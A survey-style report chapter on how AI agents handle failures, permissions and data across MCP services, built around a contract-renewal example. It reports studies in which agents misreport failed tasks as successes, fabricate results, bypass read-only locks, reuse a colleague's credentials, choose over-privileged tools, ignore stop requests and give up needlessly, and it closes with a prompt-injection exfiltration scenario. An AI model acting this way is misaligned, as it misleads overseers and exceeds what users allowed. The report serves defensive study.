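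Agents reported most of these failures as successes, so a company that reads only the closing message would miss most of them. Opus claimed success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Similarly, Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

Scores have since risen quickly. On 23 November 2026, the top score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* was 56.3%. Zapier has also revised the benchmark, so corrected tasks may explain some of the rise. Zapier reports that the best results by field in early December ranged from 43% in human resources (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 68% in marketing and operations (both Gemini 4 Neon).

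An independent version of the test separates missing work from unwanted changes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides nearly 12,000 checks into *objectives*, which the agent must achieve, and *guardrails*, which are true at the start and must stay true. These are the results for the leading models in July and in late November, the later ones from Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard:

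| | Claude Fable 5, July | Gemini 4 Neon, November |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed | 73% | 94% |
| Objectives completed without breaking guardrails | 48.6% | 79.3% |

Claude left 27% of objectives unfinished and lost another 24 points for breaking guardrails. Gemini, the best current model, left only 6% unfinished but lost about 15 points for breaking guardrails, so unwanted changes lowered its score more than missing ones did. Unwanted changes may also be harder to find afterwards, because the person checking the work knows what the agent should have done but not everything else it might have changed.

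However, counting only unwanted changes would be misleading. In November, two small Gemma 3 models averaged zero broken guardrails per task, presumably because they changed very little.

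## How agents respond when a service fails

When a call to a calendar service times out, the agent can detect the failure. A service can also return outdated or incomplete data, such as last year's price or half of a customer list, without reporting an error. An agent may recover well from timeouts and still never notice bad data.

### Errors, wrong results and missing tools

An *explicit error* is a failure that the service reports. A *silent error* is a result that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. *Missing capability* means that none of the agent's tools can do something the task requires. In the Marlow renewal, they might look like this:

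| Failure | Example | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error, temporary | The calendar has received too many requests | Wait, then retry |
| Explicit error, lasting | The calendar's vendor has retired the booking tool | Another route to the same result |
| Silent error | The customer database returns last year's price | A check against another source |
| Missing capability | The mail server can save drafts but can't send them | Stop and say what is missing |

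The agent often can't tell from a single reply which row applies. "Service unavailable" could mean that the tool will be back in ten seconds or that it will never work again. If a tool fails permanently and no other tool can do its job, the explicit error becomes a case of missing capability.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. To pass, an agent must report the failure and state that it can't complete the task, or mark which parts of its result it couldn't verify. An agent that saves Marlow's email as a draft and reports the renewal as finished would fail.

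Even the people who build such tests can misjudge which tasks are impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible tasks by removing the tools they depend on. Human reviewers checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed just over 94% as impossible, so a few could presumably still be completed.

### Where the faults arise

Two taxonomies classify faults that developers reported in public MCP projects. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 reports into 11 categories. Faults in declaring tools, running them or returning their results made up 23%, mismatched data and schemas 18%, and faults in state and configuration 17%. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sorts 407 issues and traces about 88% of the faults to the server's own setup, its tools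 or its connection to the host. In its survey of developers, faults in handling a tool's response were the most common, and two-thirds of respondents had encountered them.

Some servers report success even when the tool has failed. In one case from Owotogbe and colleagues, a notes server returned nothing when part of an address contained an underscore, even though matching notes existed. An agent searching that server for Marlow's discount would conclude that Marlow has none.

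In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind of failure is by using a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from MCP projects. Among the failures they could classify fully, 71% were explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results, and 10% delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed them. The true mix probably includes more temporary faults, because developers tend to report problems they can reproduce. It may also include more silent errors, because developers can't report faults they haven't noticed.

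The same researchers then injected faults in these proportions into 25 tasks and tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage.

Both taxonomies describe faults in or around one server, and each of the 25 tasks used a single server. They show what can go wrong with each of the renewal's four services, but not what happens when two fail together, which most fault tests also leave out. For example, *AgentCheck* (2026) covers 120 scenarios but injects only one fault at a time.

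### How silent errors get through

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared explicit and silent errors. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and the test software injected at most one fault into each run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value of the right type. A judge model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, assessed whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

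Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. But they also reported one in 26.8% of runs without a fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they recognise wrong values. If faults occurred in the proportions that Iannillo and colleagues found, and agents noticed them at these rates, silent errors would make up a fifth of all faults but about half of those that agents miss.

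Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of its data, 38% of runs ended with the agent confidently giving a wrong answer. When a tool denied access, 15% ended that way, and in 78% the agent gave no answer or admitted that it couldn't get the data. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

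In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call no more than once. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, because the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it.

These two studies concern tool use in general. The damage could be greater across services, because the agent passes each wrong value to other systems that can't detect the error. Suppose the agent has to renew every contract that ends in January, and the customer database returns only half the list. The invoices, bookings and emails will all be consistent with one another, even though they leave out half the customers due for renewal.

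### Error messages written for developers

Even an explicit error can mislead an agent. Many MCP servers wrap web services built for human developers, and their error messages are written for someone who can open a terminal or a web page. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those suggestions depended on something the server can't know about the caller. For login and credential errors, 62 of 67 suggestions were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. One reads "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", which a coding agent with a terminal can do but an agent with only MCP tools can't.

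Xu and Wu then tested how such advice affects recovery. They replayed tasks from a public benchmark up to a chosen call, made that call fail, then gave the agent one of six error texts and let it continue from there. They ran each of five OpenAI models through 168 scenarios three times per error text, for a total of 15,120 runs. A run counted as a recovery if every service ended in the right state.

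In 24 scenarios, the agent's login had expired. The agent had logged in earlier in the conversation, so it still had the credentials, and its tools included one for logging in. These are the recovery rates, in per cent:

| Model | Cause of the error only | Cause and a terminal command | Cause and the name of the login tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 58 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 57 | 89 |
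| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 46 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 6 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 57 | 88 |
| Average | 82 | 45 | 84 |

The command made every model recover less often, and the drop was by far the largest for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. In 48 of the 68 runs that Astra ended without a repair, it left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more closely, while older ones ignore the advice and log in anyway.

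Astra stopped because of the useless advice. Caution alone doesn't explain the result, because Astra logged in and finished the task in 75% of runs when the message gave only the cause. Some companies might still prefer an agent that asks before logging in again.

Messages about rate limits, which cap how many requests a caller may make, had an even larger effect. When the message was "Wait before retrying," taken from GitHub's server, agents recovered in 6% of runs. When it also named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%. With only "Operation failed," they recovered in 59%, apparently because they simply tried again. However, the test enforced no waiting time, so an immediate retry always worked, while a real service might reject it.

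When the error came from the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the wording of the error message hardly affected recovery, which varied by no more than four points.

Every repair in this test took place within the service that failed, so the results are about tool use in general. They still matter for the renewal, because its four servers may come from four developers who write messages differently.

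### Looking for another route

If retrying doesn't work, the agent has to reach its goal some other way. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested this in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools, which the agent finds by searching. Each of the 327 tasks needs at least five different tools. The benchmark can block tools that lie on the way to a solution and offer substitutes in their place. If it blocks `get_refund_status`, for example, the agent might find:

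- a tool that returns an error message
- a tool that returns a useless value, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a tool that does something related, such as `get_order_status`.

At least one route to the answer always stays open.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. Every model tested on the different types of block did worst with silent failures. When agents used a tool that had failed silently, they passed its bad value to a later call in 42% of cases, but they never passed on an error message. They were seldom fooled by tools with a related function, which made up at most 3% of the substitutes they used.

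Under blocking, 71% of the calls that brought agents no closer to the answer in failed runs came after they had already found a more useful tool, so finding the right tools wasn't the main problem. Agents tended to call whichever tools they had found most recently. Telling them to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, improved most models by less than five points.

The models also failed in different ways. With blocks in place, GPT-5.4 gave up in 81% of its analysed failures, although it had been told that every task was solvable. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was still searching at the end in 85%. Giving up openly does the least harm in a business, because nobody acts on a wrong answer.

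All the tools in PlanBench-XL draw on the same retail records, so the benchmark measures replanning among many tools but not work across services. An agent may have fewer alternatives when the services are independent. For example, if a company's billing system is down, no other service can create an invoice in it.

### Over-confidence and strategic defeatism

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of cross-server work, with 315 tools on 15 servers. Seven of the servers are *stateful sandboxes*, simulated applications that keep their data between calls. They cover an operating system, messaging, shopping, weather, flights, stocks and news. A number called a seed sets the starting data and the random tool failures, so researchers can repeat any run under the same conditions.

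A program scores each of the 47 tasks by comparing the final data with the correct result. If a task requires *T* changes and the agent makes *M* of them correctly and *B* unwanted ones, then

completion rate = *M*/*T* and misbehaving rate = *B*/*T*

An agent succeeds on a task only if it makes every required change (a completion rate of 100%) and its misbehaving rate is 0. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 55% of tasks. Three people who used the same tools through a terminal succeeded on 94%. Gemini's average completion rate was 86%, so it still made about two-thirds of the required changes, on average, in the tasks it failed.

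Li, Yang and colleagues describe two habits behind many of the failures. One is *over-confidence*, in which the agent doesn't check the current state of a service, usually because it assumes that the service starts out empty. In their example, a shopping basket already contains a banana. The agent adds the items the user asked for and pays, which buys the banana too. In the renewal, an over-confident agent would create Marlow's invoice without checking whether a colleague had already done so.

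*Strategic defeatism* means giving up after an error that the agent could have overcome, and explaining the failure as if nothing could be done. The researchers saw this most in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which succeeded on 19% of tasks. It made about three tool calls per task, while the people made between ten and eleven.

These were mostly models from 2025, so current ones may do better. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much of the difficulty comes from crossing services. It doesn't compare tasks within one application to tasks across several, and its seven applications share an operating layer and a clock, unlike independent services. Over-confidence is probably the more relevant habit for cross-server plans, because other people and programs keep changing each service while the agent is working in another.

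OpenAI's models stopped early in three of these studies: GPT-5.1 in ComplexMCP, GPT-5.4 in PlanBench-XL and GPT-6 Astra in the study of error messages. Every task in these tests had a solution, so stopping always counted as a failure. The tendency to stop early could be an advantage on a set of tasks that included impossible ones.

### Faults that retries can't fix

A retry repeats a call, so it can't remove a mistake that is already in the agent's context. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *OrchestraBench* with a chain of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. They put five kinds of fault into the prompt of a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent and ran each kind 30 times, some with automatic retries and some without.

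When a tool failed, the agent reached the right answer in every run because it did the calculation by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, it was right in 30% of runs. It was never right when the fault was *polluted context* (false information in the material it works from), conflicting results, or *premature action* (acting before it has what it needs). Retries repeated these three faults and only delayed their discovery.

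An arithmetic chain differs greatly from a set of business services, and some of these results follow from its design. If the only number the agent has is wrong, every later result will be too. The perfect score for failed tools is also unlikely to carry over to business services, since an agent can add numbers without a tool but needs one to create an invoice. When the researchers reworded the same calculation as a loan application, recovery from failed tools fell to 70%, and the three scores of zero did not change.

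When the agent received a trusted copy of the earlier value and could correct the one it had, it recovered from 67% of the faults that usually persisted. Without the copy, it rarely found the error and recovered from 8%.

### Weighing the remedies

Checks are the main defence against silent errors, but telling the agent to check isn't enough. When Kraishan instructed agents to check each result, they noticed no more faults than before. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a second, stronger model that watched the agent, together with code that compared the agent's answer with what its tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code was important, since an early version that only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

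When a tool returns a wrong value, the agent can't catch the error by checking the value it used against the tool's output, because the two match. It needs a second source. Reading Marlow's invoice back from the billing system shows whether the change took effect and for what amount, but to find out that the price was wrong, the agent has to look at the contract or last year's invoice. Having several services helps, because one often has an independent record of what another returned. If the two records disagree, *AgentAbstain* expects the agent to report the conflict and hold back the disputed action.

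None of these studies measures the effect of reading back every write. For the renewal, doing so would raise the number of calls from four to seven, which seems worthwhile when the writes include a bill.

Fallback routes probably work best if someone defines them in advance, because the agents in PlanBench-XL seldom managed long detours. The company could instruct the agent to propose two meeting times by email whenever the calendar is down. It is less clear that agents should switch tools on their own. Iannillo and colleagues compared three agent frameworks. The one that usually tried a different tool after a failure lost somewhat more quality than LangChain, which more often stopped calling tools and answered. But it also met almost four times as many faults, so the comparison isn't fair. Switching can also be risky after a timeout, because an idempotency key in one mail service won't stop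 a second service from sending the same email again.

Improving error messages has the strongest evidence and costs the least. A server's developer only has to name a tool the agent can call, which brought recovery to 84% for expired logins and 88% for rate limits. A company that uses other people's servers can't rewrite their messages, but it can have a small model delete the advice before the agent reads it. For the terminal-command message, this raised recovery from 45% to 82%, and processing all 949 messages that contained advice cost nine cents. Deleting advice suits login errors, because agents can work out the repair from the cause. For rate limits, it would do harm if it removed a useful instruction to call again, because agents that saw only the cause recovered in 5% of runs.

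Retries need a limit, because they help only with temporary faults. In the test by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry of a temporary fault had a 50% chance of working, so three retries would clear

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of such faults. More retries would add little, and no number of them would clear a permanent one. Agents don't always stop by themselves. Kraishan found that after a fault, some called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22% of runs. A limit of about three, with a longer wait each time, seems reasonable for reading data. A call that changes data also needs protection against duplicates.

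When the limit runs out and no fallback exists, the agent should stop and give an accurate account. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents asserted a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. This is consistent with Kraishan's result, because the added sentence gives the agent a way to report a failure, while Kraishan's instruction asked it to find one. For the renewal, a colleague could finish the job from a report as short as "Invoice INV-2291 exists, the call is not booked, and no email has gone out."

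## Permissions across several services

A working service can still reject a call because the agent doesn't have permission to make it. In the Marlow renewal, none of the four services has information about what the other three allow.

*Authentication* establishes who is calling a service, and *authorisation* determines what that caller may do. Suppose Ines, an account manager, asks the agent to renew Marlow's contract. The billing system may authenticate her but not authorise her to create invoices.

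The agent usually acts for her with an *access token*, a credential that lets its holder act on a service on someone's behalf. A token's *scope* is the list of actions it permits, and its *audience* is the server that should accept it. A token for the billing server might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.billing.example",
  "sub": "ines",
  "client_id": "renewal-assistant",
  "aud": "https://mcp.billing.example",
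  "scope": "accounts:read invoices:create",
  "exp": 1797346800
}
```

The first field identifies the *issuer*, the authorisation server that produced the token. The next two identify the user and the program acting for her, and the last gives the token's expiry time. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the damage.

### One grant from user to server

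OAuth is the standard way to give a program such a token without giving it the user's password. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the process for MCP. For the billing server, it runs like this:

1. The host's billing client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and points to its authorisation server.
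2. The client identifies itself there and gives the address to which replies should go.
3. The client opens Ines's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names the billing server as the audience, lists the scopes it wants, and includes a value derived from a secret that the client has just generated.
4. Ines logs in, reads which program wants which permissions, and agrees.
5. The authorisation server sends the client a single-use code through the browser.
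6. The client exchanges the code for a token. It reveals the secret at this point, so a thief who intercepted only the code can't use it.
7. The client attaches the token to every later call, and the billing server checks it each time.

A server often needs a second grant, such as the separate token a Notion server uses to call Notion on the user's behalf. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, 81 worked this way. If all four of the renewal's servers did, the plan would depend on eight tokens.

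### What separate grants do to a plan

First, a plan can prove impossible when it is already half done. Suppose Ines gave the agent read-only access to her calendar. The calendar server still lists `create_event`, because a listing describes what a tool does and needn't reflect what one user's token permits. The agent creates the invoice, and then the calendar rejects the booking. Retrying won't help unless the cause is a technical fault such as an expired token, which Owotogbe and colleagues also found in real projects.

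The server can name the missing scope in its reply, and the host can then ask Ines to grant it. This works only if she is available and has the permission herself. Some limits don't appear in any scope. The billing system may let Ines create invoices but cap them at 3000, and the agent learns about the cap only when it tries to bill 4800.

Working out the permissions in advance would avoid this, but models don't do it reliably. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making the models more generous or more cautious therefore wouldn't fix the problem. The paper concludes that authority can't be treated as a single level to raise or lower until it is right.

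The second effect is that the agent's permissions add up. If G₁ to G₄ are the sets of actions that the four tokens permit, the agent holds their union throughout the task:

G = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ G₃ ∪ G₄

The agent can still create invoices while it is writing the email. Its combined permissions may also exceed what any one person should have. Suppose Ines connects the customer database to a shared agent, and a colleague in finance connects the billing system. The company lets Ines set prices and her colleague issue invoices so that two people see every bill, but the agent can do both.

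The third effect is that the services may attribute the agent's actions to different identities. The calendar may receive Ines's token and record the booking as hers. The billing system may receive a fixed key that belongs to the agent, and the mail server may identify only the host's account. If Marlow disputes the invoice, the billing log won't show that Ines asked for it. The cap on her invoices may not apply either, because the billing system doesn't link the call to her.

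### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The operating system let a compiler write any file in a system directory because the compiler kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the file, although the user had no permission to change it.

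Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference to a file that also grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one.

*MCP-38* (2026) describes how an MCP server can become a confused deputy when it connects many clients to another service. For example, the server registers once with a billing system and uses the same client ID for every client. After a user, Ines, approves that ID, the billing system may store her choice and skip the consent page next time. An attacker who registers a client with the MCP server can then send Ines a link that starts a new grant. The billing system recognises the ID and skips the consent page, and the attacker's client gains access. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask for her consent separately for each client.

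MCP also forbids *token passthrough*, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service. According to MCP's *Security Best Practices*, the receiving service may wrongly assume that the server has already checked the token. If the calendar server forwarded Ines's token to the billing system, the billing system's log would also attribute the call to Ines, with no sign that the calendar server made it.

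The rule works together with the audience check. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* require clients to state which server a token is for and servers to reject tokens issued for others. Without these checks, a malicious calendar server that obtained Ines's billing token could create invoices with it. A server that needs to use another service has to get a separate token through a second grant like the one for Notion.

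These rules protect the tokens, but the agent can still be the confused deputy. It legitimately holds all four tokens, so if malicious text in a customer record causes it to create an invoice, the call passes every check.

### How MCP's rules changed

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a way to connect local tools. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth and recommended *dynamic client registration*, which lets a program register automatically with an authorisation server that has no record of it.

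The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced the requirement to name a token's audience, which, according to its changelog, prevents malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November version added the option of requesting further scopes as a task needs them. It also introduced a new preferred form of registration, in which a client publishes a description of itself at a web address (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

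The current version, from July 2026, tightens the rules for clients that deal with several authorisation servers, as a cross-server agent usually does. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), authorisation servers should name themselves in their replies, and clients must check any such name before they redeem a code. Otherwise, a malicious authorisation server could trick the client into sending it a code from the billing system's authorisation server. Clients also must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. Dynamic registration is now deprecated but remains available for older authorisation servers.

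Many deployed servers don't follow even the early rules. Zhou and colleagues probed 7,973 live remote servers and found that 41% required no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. Most of the open servers they looked into were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

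All 119 OAuth servers tested in depth had at least one flaw, and 97% had a flaw in dynamic registration. The sample isn't typical, because testing required dynamic registration and many locked-down corporate servers were inaccessible. The tests also predate the July 2026 version.

Token passthrough seems much rarer. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry and found token passthrough in about 0.5%, after correcting for false alarms. Only 10 of the 42 warnings about over-broad permissions that Kraishan checked were correct, so it is still unclear how many servers request more permissions than they need.

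### Do agents use more power than they need?

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent can apply it within the permissions it has been granted by choosing the least powerful tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests whether agents do this on 544 tasks. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the usual personnel process, with its checks and logs. Three others do it with far more authority, for example by writing directly to the database.

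Any of the six tools could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked. A run counted against the agent if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Tool failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 tasks after two failed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a test of harmful requests, but raised the rate at which it used needlessly powerful tools from 50% to 61%.

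In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, a follow-up with eight models, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the rate on Yang and colleagues' measure from 38% to 19%. But the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77% to 73%. It tried each ordinary tool once and then moved on to a powerful one.

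Labels worked better together with an instruction to prefer low privilege and to retry at the same level. These are the results for the five larger models, in per cent of tasks:

| Model | Used a powerful tool, no guidance | Used a powerful tool, labels and instruction | Finished without one, no guidance | Finished without one, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
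| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but it also finished few tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For the renewal, that would be safe but leave Marlow without a contract. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so current agents may behave differently.

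### What agents do after a refusal

An agent should look for another route after an outage, but doing so after a refusal can defeat a limit that somebody set on purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when someone denies a request.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models by continuing 100 real coding sessions with each. Another model wrote the user's messages and the tool results. In one scenario, the file the agent needed to change was read-only. The agents bypassed this restriction in 87% to 94% of runs, often treating it as a fault to repair.

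Lim and Neo then added a written rule against changing read-only files or their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got past the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs. Telling the agent that a limit is deliberate therefore helps. For example, a calendar can make this clear by replying "Company policy forbids agents to book customer calls" instead of "Access denied".

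In another scenario, the service rejected the agent's credentials, but the agent could access a colleague's valid ones. The agents used them in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, and in one run the work then appeared under the colleague's name. The tendency to use them may be higher, because some agents never came across the credentials.

Agents can also do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. When users only asked questions about the code, the three models changed files in 6 to 31 of 100 runs. Similarly, an agent asked "Why is Marlow's invoice so high?" might issue a new invoice instead of just answering the question.

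In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A service can also let an agent in but ask it to leave. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a server notice telling AI agents to withdraw. Among agents that received it, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always complied, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 55% to 75% of runs. When asked to stop in the middle of a task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ignored all 40 requests, while Gemini obeyed 80%. Software that ended the agent's loop when it detected the notice worked in all 120 runs. These models are older, but a service that must keep an agent out should probably still revoke its token.

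### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a narrower token. A token for the renewal could permit a single invoice of up to 4800 for account `MP-88` within the next hour. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) also proposes that agents give up permissions they no longer need, so the agent could release its billing token before writing the email.

Defining such tokens for a general-purpose agent is hard. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a language model can act as almost any program, so the permissions it needs are difficult to list in advance. If the token is too narrow, the service rejects a legitimate call and may leave the renewal half done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongful denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as how many attacks a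 system blocks.

There may also be no single narrowest grant. Suppose the agent can learn Marlow's price from either the customer database or old invoices. Permission to read either source is enough, and neither permission includes the other, so someone has to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds no standard rule for such choices, and rating scales can hide the need to make them. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11.

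The company could instead ask Ines to approve each step. The cost is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. That figure alone doesn't show a problem, since most requests may deserve approval. Other evidence is more worrying:

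- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run without asking.
- In a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people write their own rules in advance. Agents working under these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them.

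People may pay more attention to approval requests if they get fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a whole plan. Ines could approve "Bill Marlow 4800, book Tuesday at ten, then email them" once, and the agent would ask again only if something changed.

Central control moves the work from users to the company. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway that logs users in and keeps their tokens, so the agent's software never receives them. The gateway also distinguishes calls made for a user from calls made by a program running on its own, such as a scheduled renewal.

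Central defaults seem to help. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers behind the gateway of Smithery, a hosting platform, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere were open, though that was only seven servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend a central layer. However, a breach of the gateway could expose every user's access to every service at once.

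The company can also keep *delegation records*, which link each call to the user, the agent and the original request. The billing log could then read "Ines, through renewal-assistant, for Marlow's 2027 renewal". But every service has to accept and store this information, and a service that accepts only a fixed key can't. The records also wouldn't prevent a wrong invoice, though they would help explain it.

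For the renewal, a narrow billing token and one approval of the whole plan seem worthwhile. A gateway makes more sense for a company with many agents.

### Is least privilege enough?

Even if every token is as narrow as possible, a renewal with a discount needs permission to change Marlow's price and to create an invoice. If the company requires two people to see every bill, combining these permissions breaks the rule, but reviewing each service separately would not reveal the problem. Removing either permission would make the task impossible.

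*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons why least privilege is not enough for agents. The other is that an agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

A stricter application of least privilege would let the agent bill only a price that somebody else has approved. That would work, but the billing system can't enforce it without information from the customer database, because the rule concerns how two actions relate and neither token can express that alone.

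*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would give the auditor the rows the user wanted to leave out.

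To catch such cases, their monitor records where each file came from. If an agent writes a file z from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the file inherits all of their origins:

L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ)

The monitor can then warn that the attachment derives from the full rows, even if its name is `report.csv`.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people notice these problems. They split 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval request, and each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones:

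| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Arranging it by consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with a short description. Unsafe requests would be much rarer in real use than the one in two tested here, so people might be less alert.

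In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could also block calls, the share of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43% to 5%. For the renewal, such a monitor would have to run in the host or a gateway, because all the calls pass through there.

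## Data and instructions that cross between services

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do in each service, but not what it carries between services. For the Marlow renewal, the agent needs permission to read the customer record and send email, which is enough for it to email the record to a stranger.

### How safe servers form an unsafe combination

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that three capabilities are dangerous together:

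- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out.

If one agent can read untrusted text, access private data, and send data to outsiders, an attacker can plant instructions in text that the agent will read. The agent may then fetch private data and send it to the attacker, even though every server works as its developer intended.

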